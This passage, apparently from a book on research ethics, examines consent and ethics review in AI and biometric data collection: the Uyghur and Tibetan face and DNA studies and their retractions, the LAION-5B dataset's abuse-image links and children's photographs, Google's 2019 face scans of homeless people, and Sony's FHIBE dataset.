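| Did the makers notify the people in the data? | Posters stood at the entrances to the area. The team doesn't know how many people read them. |
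| Did the people consent? | The team did not report asking anyone individually. It kept everyone who did not request erasure. |
| Can they revoke their consent? | They can ask the laboratory to erase their data, but it cannot erase copies that others have downloaded. |
| Has anyone analyzed the potential impact on the people in the data? | Probably not. The team expected uses in security and surveillance. |

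Tomasi believed he was following the board's guidelines, so he might have written "IRB approved" in good faith. But to describe the outcomes and link to the documents, he would have had to reopen the approval, and he would probably have noticed the word "indoor" in it while describing a video of people crossing a lawn. If he had missed it, a reader who followed the link could have caught it in 2016, before other researchers built seven more datasets from the files.

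## Face and DNA data from Uyghurs and Tibetans

Unlike the Duke students who disliked the cameras, Tibetans, and Uyghurs in the Xinjiang region of western China, have reason to fear the police if they object to data collection. Researchers with ties to the Chinese state have photographed their faces and taken their blood, often reporting both written consent and an ethics committee's approval.

The BBC's *Australia's Curtin University wants 'unethical' AI study retracted* reports that human rights groups believe China has detained more than a million Uyghurs in "re-education centres" and sentenced hundreds of thousands to prison. China denies mistreating Uyghurs. In Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent*, Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven who works on DNA analysis, says that Chinese police combine a national DNA database with cameras and face recognition to monitor Uyghurs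 and Tibetans. Someone living under this system may sign a researcher's consent form because refusing seems dangerous, and the signature will look the same as one given freely. Consent given out of fear would not meet the Belmont Report's principle of respect for persons.

### Three hundred students at Dalian

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, built a dataset of faces to find out which parts of a face reveal a person's ethnic group. They photographed 100 Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean students aged 18 to 22 at Dalian Minzu University, a Chinese university for ethnic minorities. IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, describes the study and its aftermath in its investigation *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*.

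The best region for telling the three groups apart was a T-shaped area around the eyes, nose and mouth, which gave an accuracy of 78%. Guessing among three equal groups would be right a third of the time. The team also found that these T-shaped regions were not suitable for general face recognition, so the method was poor at identifying individuals.

The team suggested that the work might help anthropologists study how facial features evolved, but also wrote that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security", as Needham reported for Reuters in September 2021. The Chinese government funded the study. Chinese companies, including Megvii and Hikvision, which had also used the DukeMTMC videos, have offered cameras or software that detect Uyghur-looking people. IPVM did not trace any of these products to the students' photographs, and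 found no evidence of similar products that detect Tibetans or Koreans.

### An approval letter that came late

The researchers sent their publisher, Wiley, an undated and unsigned consent form and an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University. The form described the purpose of the research only as "non-commercial", so a student could sign it without learning that the pictures would train a program to recognize Uyghurs. The letter was dated two months after the researchers submitted the paper. They said they took the photographs in 2014, so the approval probably came years later, too late to affect recruitment.

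Even the 2014 date is doubtful. In an expression of concern (2020), the journal's editor and Wiley noted that images from the same dataset had apparently appeared in a 2010 article and in another article whose authors dated the collection to 2012. The authors gave no information that could settle the date.

Nobody has published what the university's committee discussed, but it could hardly have missed the possible harm to the groups, since the paper's title contains the words "ethnicity recognition" and the paper proposed uses in public security. The students also depended for their degrees on the university that approved the study.

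The paper drew wide attention in May 2019, when the graduate student Os Keyes posted it on Twitter. That November Wiley defended it as being "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and argued that face recognition research benefits from including people who are not white. Including more varied faces can make a system fairer at identifying individuals. But that argument does not fit a program that sorts people by ethnicity, because the people pictured benefit only if they want to be sorted that way.

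One author, Wanquan Liu, had worked at Curtin University in Australia for two decades. In August 2021, Curtin found that he had breached the Australian research code because he "did not gain informed consent" or the required ethics approvals, and asked Wiley to retract the paper. Liu had refused to answer some of the allegations, fallen ill during the investigation and resigned. He had already taken up a post at Sun Yat-sen University in China.

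Wiley did not retract the paper. In a January 2022 note, it said that Dalian Minzu University had approved the research and Curtin had not, and it removed Liu's Curtin affiliation from the paper. A corrected expression of concern, the latest notice (2024), adds a 2012 master's thesis to the list of earlier works that seem to use the same images. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) retracted a different paper based on the same faces because the database had been deleted and the authors did not answer when asked about consent. The IEEE's approach seems better. When a paper studies a group under surveillance, only its authors can produce evidence of consent, so their silence should count against it.

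### The DNA papers

Forensic laboratories identify people by short tandem repeats (STRs), short DNA sequences that repeat a different number of times in different people. To judge how strong the evidence from a match is, a laboratory has to know how common the pattern is in the relevant population, so researchers collect reference samples from many ethnic groups. Men in the same paternal line often share patterns on the Y chromosome, so one man's blood sample can lead police to brothers and cousins who never gave one.

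Moreau found that more than 20% of the research on population forensic genetics in China between 2011 and 2018 focused on Uyghurs, who make up less than 1% of the population. He told Retraction Watch in 2020 (*Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted*) that over 100 articles on Tibetan and Muslim minorities had at least one co-author from the Chinese police. Pesquisa FAPESP reported in 2024 that his complaints had led journals to retract 30 papers since 2019. Three later retractions, described below, bring the total to at least 33.

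More than half of the retractions came in February 2024, when Wiley's *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers, citing "inconsistencies between the consent documentation and the research reported". One was a study of blood from 120 Tibetans in Lhasa that reported written consent from everyone and approval from Fudan University's ethics committee, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Moreau had complained to the editor-in-chief in March 2021, and eight of the journal's 25 editors resigned that year over its handling of the matter. Not all 18 papers concerned minorities. One retraction notice (2024) covers a study of Han people, China's majority, in Dalian, whose consent did not cover sharing their data.

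Some of the other papers had no valid approval. One paper's corresponding author admitted that no committee had approved it, contrary to its ethics statement, and a journal retracted it in 2020. Radio Free Asia's *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend* reports that Elsevier retracted a 2019 paper on populations in Xinjiang because the sample collectors had not obtained the necessary approval. In March 2024 Frontiers asked the ethics committee named in a paper on Uyghur, Kazakh and Hui people about its decision, but the committee could not confirm that it had ever reviewed the study, according to the retraction notice (2024).

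Springer Nature retracted three papers in 2021, mainly over consent and what the paperwork covered. It withdrew one from *Human Genetics* over doubts about how the researchers had obtained consent, and both lead authors agreed, The Intercept (2021) reported. The editors of the *International Journal of Legal Medicine* decided that the authors' documents contained too little about the scope of the study, according to Hao, Liu and Jiang's *Retraction Note to*. Caixia Li, one of those authors, who was the chief forensic scientist at China's Ministry of Public Security, objected on behalf of them all.

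These reasons mostly concern documents, which an editor in another country can read and compare. Scientific Reports came closer to the main worry, consent, in June 2024, when it retracted a study of 1,842 people from four ethnic groups in Xinjiang. The editors feared that people's freedom to refuse had been compromised because a police officer may have been on the team that took their blood (Zhan, Adnan and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*).

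Two more retractions followed at the end of 2025. In November, *Forensic Sciences Research*, a journal that Oxford University Press published for an academy under China's justice ministry, retracted a study of Uyghur DNA that had two co-authors in Denmark. The authors had written that Danish law did not require approval. After a long investigation, the publisher could not establish whether that was true, according to the retraction notice (2025). In December, Frontiers retracted a paper on the Qiang, a people who speak a Tibeto-Burman language, because the authors had not obtained proper consent to collect and use identifiable DNA data. The authors disagreed, according to the notice (2025).

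Oxford University Press had already decided to stop publishing *Forensic Sciences Research* after its 2025 volume. The journal announced that KeAi, Elsevier's publishing partner in China, would take over publication in 2026, according to The Independent's *Oxford University Press halts publication of China-sponsored journal after years of outrage* (2025).

### When the board and the police share an employer

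Moreau argues that the involvement of public security authorities "voids any notion of free informed consent". Their involvement also undermines the ethics committee's freedom to decide. If the researchers include police officers and the committee sits at a state university, refusing approval would require state employees to obstruct the police in a region where the government treats a whole people as a security problem. A subject who felt pressured would have to complain to the same authority.

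An ethics committee at Shihezi University approved a study of Uyghur residents of Tumshuq, a city in Xinjiang controlled by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada had placed the corps under sanctions for abuses against Uyghurs. The corps also runs the university's medical school, according to Henryk Szadziewski of the Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP), who alerted the journal that published the study, *BMC Public Health*. The journal retracted the paper in August 2023 because the researchers had not obtained appropriate approval before recruiting people, according to *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted*, a Nature news article reprinted by UHRP.

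This argument is incomplete because it relies on whom the committees answer to, and no outsider has seen minutes showing that one deferred to the police. Some committees may have reviewed studies carefully. But outsiders cannot tell which ones did, so approval is weak evidence of either careful review or deference.

Some ethics committees outside China also lack independence. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* (Frank, Bik and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from an infectious disease institute in Marseille, France, that had its own ethics committee. French government inspectors had found that the committee's six members were close to the institute or had an interest in its research. The form they used did not present the study protocol. Frank and colleagues obtained the approvals cited in 374 papers, some through French public records requests, and found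 that at least 304 of the papers (81%) described work the approvals did not cover. The same approval number appeared in 258 papers.

### Defenses and the case against a boycott

Many of the authors dispute the retractions. Dennis McNevin, an Australian co-author of the Scientific Reports study, told Nature before the study was retracted that police often help with research in forensic population genetics. This is true in many countries, so a police affiliation alone doesn't prove coercion. The defense is weaker in Xinjiang, where an officer who helps collect blood may belong to the force that decides who is detained.

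Editors also struggle to judge consent from abroad. They cannot safely interview the donors, and the paperwork may look perfect even if a signature was forged or coerced. MDPI, another publisher, investigated seven papers in its journal *Genes* and found no ethical flaws, although one had several authors who worked for the justice ministry's forensic academy in Shanghai. At least 70 of the papers Moreau questioned were still under investigation after more than two years. He called such delays "editorial misconduct". *PLOS ONE* acted faster, retracting a study of Tibetan blood samples three months after his complaint because the authors' documents did not prove either consent or approval.

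Some researchers wanted to go further and boycott Chinese science. David Curtis, a geneticist at University College London, resigned as editor-in-chief of the *Annals of Human Genetics* after it and four other journals refused to publish an article suggesting that journals take a stand over Xinjiang. The journals said a boycott would be unfair and counterproductive, according to *Science journal editor quits over China boycott article*. They had a point, since a boycott would punish Chinese scientists who have nothing to do with the police and would do nothing about Marseille. Extra scrutiny of studies that have police authors or involve people who cannot safely refuse avoids both problems. In 2021, MDPI introduced additional checks for research on vulnerable groups.

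Removing data also leaves minorities less well represented in genetic databases, which makes forensic statistics about them less reliable. But poor coverage may protect people whom the state is trying to track.

### What face researchers thought in 2020

Nature surveyed 480 researchers in face recognition, computer vision and AI in 2020, about two thirds of them from Europe and North America. According to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*, 71% thought that biometric research on vulnerable populations was or might be unethical, while about a quarter accepted it if people consented. Around 15% opposed any research into sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or sexual identity, and over 40% would require consent for it.

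Just under half of the 480 respondents said that face recognition research should depend on approval from a review board or similar body, but far fewer were confident that these boards could review it properly. 193 wanted researchers to get specific consent from the people shown in ordinary photographs, while nearly 20% thought they could use any picture they found online, as ID Tech Wire reported. The field had no agreed rule on consent two years after the Dalian paper.

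### Checks beyond the approval number

An editor, a collaborator or a laboratory reusing the data could make the fairly simple comparisons that revealed most of the problems in these papers.

| What to check | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| The date of the approval against the dates of collection and submission | The Dalian letter came two months after submission |
| Earlier papers that use the same data | Images dated to 2014 had apparently appeared in 2010 |
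| Whether the named committee confirms its decision | The committee in the 2024 Frontiers case could not |
| The full approval and consent form against the methods | 304 of the 374 Marseille papers went beyond their approvals |
| Who took the samples, wrote the paper and paid for it | A police officer may have helped to collect the Xinjiang blood |

Sometimes an ethics problem is visible in the paper itself. A 2018 article in *Forensic Sciences Research* stated that the work involved no human participants, but also described taking people's blood. The journal issued an expression of concern in 2024, only after somebody pointed out the contradiction.

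Szadziewski suggests checking authors' institutions against sanctions lists. This catches direct links, but the Tumshuq study listed a medical school as the affiliation, and a reader would have had to know who ran the school to see the link. Collaborators abroad can do more, because they can ask to see the forms before anyone collects data and can take the project to their own board. Liu's colleagues at Curtin had no chance to do this, since the university says it did not know about his part in the study.

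Laboratories that reuse DNA data have a harder task. Databases formally remove records from retracted articles, and in 2023 an advisory board of the International Society of Forensic Genetics suggested also discarding data whenever consent was probably missing. In *Y-Chromosomal Variation in Uyghurs from Kazakhstan Reveals High Paternal Diversity*, Zhabagin, Bukayev and colleagues (2026) avoided collecting samples in Xinjiang by testing 596 Uyghur men in Kazakhstan. But they compared the results with Xinjiang Uyghur profiles from an international reference database, and found no statistically significant difference between the two populations after correcting for the number of tests. Finding out how researchers obtained the Xinjiang profiles requires tracing them back to the original studies. The new data may also describe Uyghurs in Xinjiang quite well, although the men tested in Kazakhstan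 could not consent for them.

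## LAION-5B and the collection of web images at scale

LAION-5B is a collection of links to 5.85 billion captioned images on the web. The non-profit Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network (LAION) made it to give researchers outside the big companies the kind of training data those companies keep private. LAION asked a US university whether the project needed a review board, and university staff said it did not. The DNA studies in Xinjiang, by contrast, usually named an ethics committee. Outsiders later found that some of the links in LAION-5B led to images of child sexual abuse, and others to family photographs of children whose parents had never heard of LAION.

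### From Common Crawl to 5.85 billion pairs

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they started with Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008. Their programs searched it for images with alt-text, the short description that a browser shows if a picture fails to load and that screen readers read aloud to blind people. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the pictures, and the team discarded tiny files and captions of fewer than five characters.

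The main filter was CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture and a text into lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. A higher score means a closer match between picture and text. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 2.32 billion English pairs, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion with no clear language. In March 2022 LAION began releasing the links, captions and scores, but not the pictures.

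CLIP's score measures only how well a caption fits its picture, so a private photograph with an accurate caption passes the filter. The team trained a separate classifier for sexual content, which flagged about 3% of the images. They tried to filter out illegal material but kept other offensive images, tagged with a warning, so that safety researchers could study them.

### What the makers wrote in the datasheet

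The paper includes a full datasheet. In answer to its question about ethics review, Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that they had corresponded with the University of Washington's human subjects office, which "stated that the work did not require IRB review" because the data were public and "we do not intervene with the people depicted in the data". They added that the ethics review at NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, had found no serious ethical issues.

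This answer is much better than "IRB approved", since readers learn which office decided, what it decided and why. But the makers did not provide the requested link to supporting documents. Nobody outside can tell whether the office knew that the collection would include sexual images, or whether it classified the work as exempt or as not involving human subjects. The claim that the data were public also fits poorly with another answer, where the makers assumed that everything they found "was intended to be shared freely" but admitted that some websites may have hosted confidential data.

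The LAION-5B paper states that "Individuals were not notified about the data collection." On consent, it explains that the dataset's makers followed each site's robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, and "thus users consent to their sites being crawled". It concedes that people in the photographs might not have agreed to the upload. That largely defeats the claim of consent, because the pupils pictured on a school's website, for example, do not run the site, and many operators never write a robots.txt file.

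People who want to withdraw first have to know that LAION exists. They can then look for their pictures with its search tool, ask the host to delete them, or ask LAION to remove the link.

The makers of LAION-5B acknowledged other risks, including that face recognition could identify people in the images. They wrote that one team's use of the data for face research showed how others might misuse it. In discussing the dataset's impact, they cited a 2021 audit by Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe of LAION-400M, their earlier and smaller dataset. They warned that models trained on the new data could reinforce stereotypes about marginalized communities, and that putting such models into products without further curation was "neither safe nor responsible". They also ruled out military and surveillance uses.

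LAION released the links and captions under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse them for any purpose, including commercial use, with credit. The LAION-5B paper cites the image generator Stable Diffusion as evidence that the dataset is useful. Stability AI, the company behind that generator, helped pay for the dataset.

### DataComp's borrowed answer

A year later, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the same archive, in *DataComp*. Several people worked on both datasets, and the University of Washington was again among the institutions. In reply to the ethics-review question, Gadre and colleagues reported what the LAION team had written, pointed to their own stricter safety measures, and admitted that "a formal ethics review has not been conducted to date."

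| Matter | LAION-5B | CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | A university office said that the work did not require it | None; the makers cited the answer for LAION-5B |
| Notice to people pictured | None | None |
| Consent | The makers followed robots.txt; people pictured may not have agreed to the upload | The same, with medical images named as an example |
| Removal | Search tool and request form | LAION's request form |
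| Sexual images | Tagged, and mostly kept | Discarded if the filters caught them |
| Faces | Left visible | Blurred automatically by the download software |

The Washington office's opinion concerned a different, smaller dataset, so it could not cover CommonPool. Yet CommonPool's team, without any review, did more to protect people. Its filters for explicit images and toxic text removed about 19% of the downloaded pairs. The face blurring offers less protection than it seems to, because CommonPool, too, consists of links, and the original pictures stay online unblurred. Gadre and colleagues also warned that the face detector could miss some people.

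### Abuse images and children's photographs

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms, reported that LAION-5B contained more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse*. Thiel used software that compares the digital fingerprints of images with those of known abuse images. Child-protection experts checked the results and confirmed 1,008 live links.

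Each such image records a crime, and each new copy harms the child again. The images may also harm other children. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that the material had made it easier for some AI tools to produce realistic fakes of children. How much it contributed is hard to establish because the confirmed links made up a tiny share of the dataset.

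Human Rights Watch searched LAION-5B for ordinary photographs of children. It reported finding 170 from Brazil in June 2024 and another 190 from Australia that July. It had examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 images. Because its researchers were looking for such pictures, the share they found cannot be projected onto the rest. One picture's caption gave two small boys' full names, their ages and the name of their preschool. Another picture came from a YouTube video that its owner had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of search results.

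Some of the Australian photographs showed First Nations children from several peoples. Human Rights Watch pointed out that many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photographs of the dead during mourning. A family can ask a school to take a picture down, but it cannot make a company remove the picture from a model already trained on it. Reproducing a photograph against mourning restrictions harms the group, and a parent's permission to use it on a school website would not have addressed that harm.

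LAION (2024) gave a different account of the numbers. It said it received 399 links from Human Rights Watch and found private information behind only some of them, but removed every matching link anyway.

### Hateful captions

Two papers from the same audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) and *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B. The auditors ran captions through software that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, targeted or aggressive, and flagged a caption if any of the three scores passed 0.5. They flagged about 0.34% of captions in the larger dataset, a rate nearly 12% higher than in the smaller one. If that rate held throughout the English part of LAION-5B, about 8 million captions would be flagged.

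The software ignores context, so it may flag a news report that quotes a slur. Such errors should affect both datasets about equally, so the increase is more reliable than the total. The auditors found the increase at every cutoff they used. They suggested two causes. The LAION team had lowered the CLIP threshold for English from 0.3 to 0.28, and it may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of the web in its rush to expand the dataset.

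### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on December 19, 2023, the day of Thiel's report. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) stressed that it offered only links, not images. That is accurate, and one advantage of links is that when a host deletes a picture, later downloads no longer include it. But anyone who had used the links in the previous 20 months could still have the pictures. LAION urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. Duke had made no such request when it closed the DukeMTMC site.

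LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links, and Thiel sent another 3,114. LAION compared these with fingerprints of its own images, which it had stored in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so nobody had to open a suspect link. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported, and then filtered more widely using caption keywords and its own classifier's scores. The classifier had already given almost all the matching images very high scores for unsafe content, which makes LAION's earlier decision to tag such images but keep them harder to defend.

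LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and said it refuted claims of many thousands. Its own figures don't support so firm a conclusion. The two organizations' lists produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 came only from Thiel's much shorter list, which a single researcher compiled by searching this dataset. Some of Thiel's entries were suspected rather than confirmed cases, but matching against known images cannot show how many unknown ones remain. Fingerprints of this type also match only identical files, so a resized copy would be missed.

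Re-LAION-5B has about 5.5 billion pairs. Users must give their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. In 2026 Hugging Face still offered the English part of the stricter of the dataset's two versions to people who shared their contact details, and recorded 4,269 downloads in a month. The Hugging Face page has no dataset card, so it does not include the answers on review and consent. It lists models last updated in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned version existed, so they must have been trained on older data. Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce abuse images.

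### Why a US board might have found nothing to review

The Common Rule probably did not apply to LAION-5B, because Hugging Face and Stability AI funded the dataset and much of the team was in Germany. The University of Washington's office presumably gave its opinion because two of the university's researchers took part.

If the rule had applied, a reviewer would have faced the same choices as in the earlier example of 100,000 profile photographs, and could have decided in a few minutes that pictures on open websites are not private.

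A more careful reviewer might have objected that LAION-5B's makers expected the dataset to contain confidential data and that some captions name the person pictured. The reviewer could still have exempted the work because the data were publicly available. That exemption also covers children's data and pictures that are online because somebody made a mistake or committed a crime.

Even a full board would probably have waived the consent requirement, and under the rule on long-range effects it would have had to disregard how image generators might later use the data.

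### What a board could have asked for

A full board could still have prevented some of the harm. Releasing the dataset itself exposes children's photographs and links to abuse images, so a board is allowed to consider those harms. Birhane and her colleagues published their audit of LAION-400M in October 2021, while LAION-5B was still being collected and five months before its release. A board member who had read it would have had reason to ask what the team would do about illegal images and why it planned to tag sexual content instead of deleting it.

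The board could then have required the team, as a condition of approval, to check the dataset against child-protection organizations' lists, remove sexual images, blur faces and make users apply for access. All of this was technically possible in 2022. Gadre and colleagues blurred faces a year later, and LAION adopted the lists and the access form after the scandal forced it to. The lists might have caught only about half of the 2,236 links, but deleting everything that the team's own classifier scored as unsafe would have removed most of the others.

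The board had authority over the Washington researchers but not over LAION, which could have gone ahead without them. A board member in Seattle would probably not have known about First Nations mourning customs or thought to ask about them.

### The defense from openness

Schuhmann and colleagues argued that an open dataset lets the public see what web-crawled collections contain and lets researchers trace a model's faults to its data. They said that most companies build their image datasets by similar crawling and disclose nothing about them. OpenAI, for example, never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. After withdrawing LAION-5B, LAION repeated the case for openness, saying that anyone can inspect an open dataset and help improve it.

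Thiel, Human Rights Watch and the researchers who audited LAION's captions for hateful content could do their work only because they could search the data. LAION improved its tags after the 2021 audit and removed links after the later reports. Laboratories with old copies can compare them with the new version and delete the entries that were removed. Outsiders cannot do such checks on closed datasets, several of which may contain the same images.

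But the argument justifies letting outsiders inspect the data, not letting everyone download it before anyone has checked it. Since 2024, LAION has asked users who they are and what they want the data for. An organization that vets applicants could turn away its critics, or groups that aren't AI laboratories, such as Human Rights Watch. An independent body could decide on access for auditors instead. Open release also leaves the people in the pictures to bear the harm from each mistake, and they gain little when someone finds it 20 months later.

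LAION complained that it learned of the Stanford report from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although by its account Thiel's group had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the responsible organization first. The criticism is fair, and an earlier warning would have shortened the exposure, but it would not have changed LAION's decision to release the links without checking them against the lists.

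Under this defense, public scrutiny should also make later datasets better. In August 2026, *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina et al., 2026) presented 1.3 billion links to online videos. The researchers had downloaded 80 million of the videos, 97% of them from YouTube. They applied no additional safety filters during collection, on the grounds that the platforms already moderate their content. They used residential proxies, which make requests appear to come from home internet connections, and acknowledged that such platforms can restrict access. Using these proxies is hard to reconcile with the earlier idea that a site's owner consents by letting crawlers in.

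The release terms are stricter than in 2022. The project page, *LAION Big Video Dataset*, links to a privacy policy, allows research use only, and requires institutions to accept terms before downloading the videos themselves. But the paper has no datasheet and does not mention an ethics review. Its limitations section discusses bias but not the privacy of the people filmed. Anyone with the link can open an "unlisted" video like the one Human Rights Watch traced, so a crawl that collects links can pick up other unlisted videos.

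## Google's 2019 face scans and Sony's 2025 face dataset

LAION gathered its images without contacting anyone. A company can instead ask people for their pictures and pay them. Companies have a reason to ask darker-skinned people in particular, because face recognition has often worked worse for them. If a phone unlocks for its white owners but not its Black ones, its training data probably needs more Black faces. But researchers have exploited some of these communities before, and a company in a hurry may look for whoever is easiest to persuade.

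Developers who only want to test a finished system for bias have a similar problem. Alice Xiang, who heads AI governance at Sony, called it a "catch-22" in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), because measuring unfairness meant using public datasets whose makers had often neither asked nor paid the people pictured. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) adds that some developers responded by not checking for bias at all.

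### Five dollars for a "selfie game"

On October 2, 2019, the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had gone to several US cities to scan the faces of Black people. Google was preparing the Pixel 4, a phone that would unlock when its owner looked at it. Google had hired the contractors through Randstad, a Dutch staffing agency.

The contractors offered a $5 gift card to people who filled in a demographic survey and played what they called "a selfie game", which included following a dot on a phone screen. Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces* (2019) explains that the phone was capturing images of the players, many of whom later said they had not known. Unnamed workers told the Daily News that Randstad managers had urged them to rush people through the consent forms and say the phone was not recording.

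In 11Alive's *Atlanta demands Google explain 'profoundly alarming' report accusing company of targeting homeless*, one former worker said the contractors in Atlanta had orders to look for homeless Black people because "they're the least likely to say anything to the media". Another said the contractors in California sought out homeless people and students, who would probably want the gift cards.

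Atlanta's city attorney, Nina Hickson, wrote to Google two days after the report to demand an explanation. Google suspended the research and began an investigation. According to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019), two Google executives told colleagues in an email that they had wanted a feature that worked "across different skin tones and face shapes". They called the reported tactics "very disturbing" and said they had instructed the contractors to be truthful and to obtain consent. Randstad did not respond to the Times and declined to comment to 11Alive.

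Google later confirmed that it was changing how it gathers face data. 11Alive reported that Google's investigation had found that the program violated company policy, while WTSP, a Florida television station, attributed the violation to the contractor. The difference matters for deciding who was to blame, since one of the unnamed workers had said that no Google manager was present when the order to focus on homeless people came. That order is the worst part of the story and the least certain, because only anonymous workers described it and the executives' email did not confirm it. Google's own finding makes the broader complaint about consent much more credible.

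Wanting Black faces in the data was reasonable. But if the workers' account is right, the contractors were wrong to choose people because they were poor and unlikely to speak out. The Belmont Report had warned against this kind of selection forty years earlier, under its principle of justice.

Some critics also objected to the aim. Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition* quotes Malkia Devich Cyril, founder of the racial justice organization MediaJustice, who argued that nobody should be trying to make face recognition "easier to use against people of color". The objection is stronger for police searches than for unlocking phones. A phone compares a face only with its owner's, and a Black customer benefits when that works properly. Police may compare a face with thousands of others, and better accuracy then helps whoever runs the search.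 A company could use the same scans to improve both kinds of system, so people asked for a scan need to know which kind they are helping to build and whether that could change.

### Why no board had to approve the scans

Google was paying for the research, so the Common Rule did not require it to consult a review board. Yourell, McAlister and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Ethics* that journals usually require a board's approval before they publish research on people, which gives companies that want to publish a reason to seek it. A company that only wants a better phone does not have that incentive. *Exploring Ethics* also notes that the private sector accounted for more than 70% of US research and development spending in 2017, so this gap in oversight is substantial.

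Journal publication does not always ensure ethical oversight. In 2012, Facebook researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether moods spread between people, relying on the site's terms of service for consent. No review board oversaw the experiment. The journal that published it later added an expression of concern about the missing consent, but Facebook faced no legal consequences.

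If Google had asked a board to review the project anyway, the board would have read the consent form, asked how the contractors would choose people, and probably questioned approaching people on the street who might badly need $5. The volunteers would have been human subjects under the Common Rule, unlike most people in scraped photographs, because the contractors dealt with them face to face.

A review board might still have approved the project without preventing the harm. Google's written requirements already called for informed consent, and a plan based on them would have looked acceptable. The reported harm came from what managers told workers to do on the street. A board would not have seen this, just as Duke's board did not see the outdoor cameras. Google could have found out more easily, by sending an employee along unannounced or by phoning a few volunteers afterwards to ask what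 they thought they had signed.

### How Sony AI collected its faces

In November 2025 Sony AI, a research division of the Sony Group, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), and *Nature* published the research behind it. FHIBE is a set of photographs for testing whether computer vision systems work equally well for different people. According to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*, it contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Its rules forbid using the images to train AI, except for tools that detect or reduce bias.

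*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes the collection in unusual detail. Sony started with ten data vendors, tried out six and hired four, which recruited people online to submit photographs of themselves. Participants had to pass a short English test because all the materials were in English. Sony excluded adults whose disability or illness might leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse. It also excluded children, although Xiang acknowledged that including them would have made the dataset more useful.

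Residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. The exclusion of the four states was probably a legal precaution, since Illinois, Texas and Washington have specific laws on biometric data. As a result, Black residents of Chicago or Houston could not join a project meant to make AI work better for Black people.

Sony required the vendors' invitations to state the project's purpose, the pay range, and that strangers would be able to download participants' pictures. People also read about specific dangers, such as deepfakes and fake dating profiles. Every photographed subject signed a consent form, and software erased bystanders. The invitation mentioned developing AI as well as evaluating it, so the dataset's rules permit fewer uses than people were told to expect.

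Sony's vendors had to pay participants at least the hourly minimum wage where they lived. That rule alone would not have ruled out Google's $5 gift cards. At the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, $5 pays for about 41 minutes, and a selfie game presumably takes less. An hourly wage also covers only the time spent taking and uploading photographs, which Sony may keep for up to 20 years.

Participants in Sony's dataset can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their pay. Sony promises to act on a request within 30 days. It then releases a new version without the images and emails every registered user, asking them to delete the old one. Withdrawal does not affect publications or software that others have already derived from the data, and participants agreed to this in advance. Jinru Xue, an engineer on the project, admitted in Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) to worrying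 about "people pulling out and leaving us with nothing."

Sony has since used its power to recall copies, though for a different reason. In October 2026 it moved FHIBE to Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing data. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026) ended the licenses of everyone who had downloaded the dataset from the old site and required them to delete it. Sony cannot inspect their computers, but it has a list of these users and a contract with them, both of which Duke lacked when it took its campus videos offline.

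### What the FHIBE review covered

In answer to the ethics-review question, Hutiri and Hoag report that WCG, a commercial review company, gave the project board approval before collection began. Sony's lawyers, outside counsel and the company's AI Ethics Office also assessed the project, and it went through a separate internal research ethics review.

Companies without their own board commonly pay an outside one for a review. Yourell and colleagues advise companies to compare commercial boards on speed, cost and experience, and to consider nonprofit or community-based panels. A board that competes for customers has some reason to be lenient with them, though nothing suggests that WCG was careless here.

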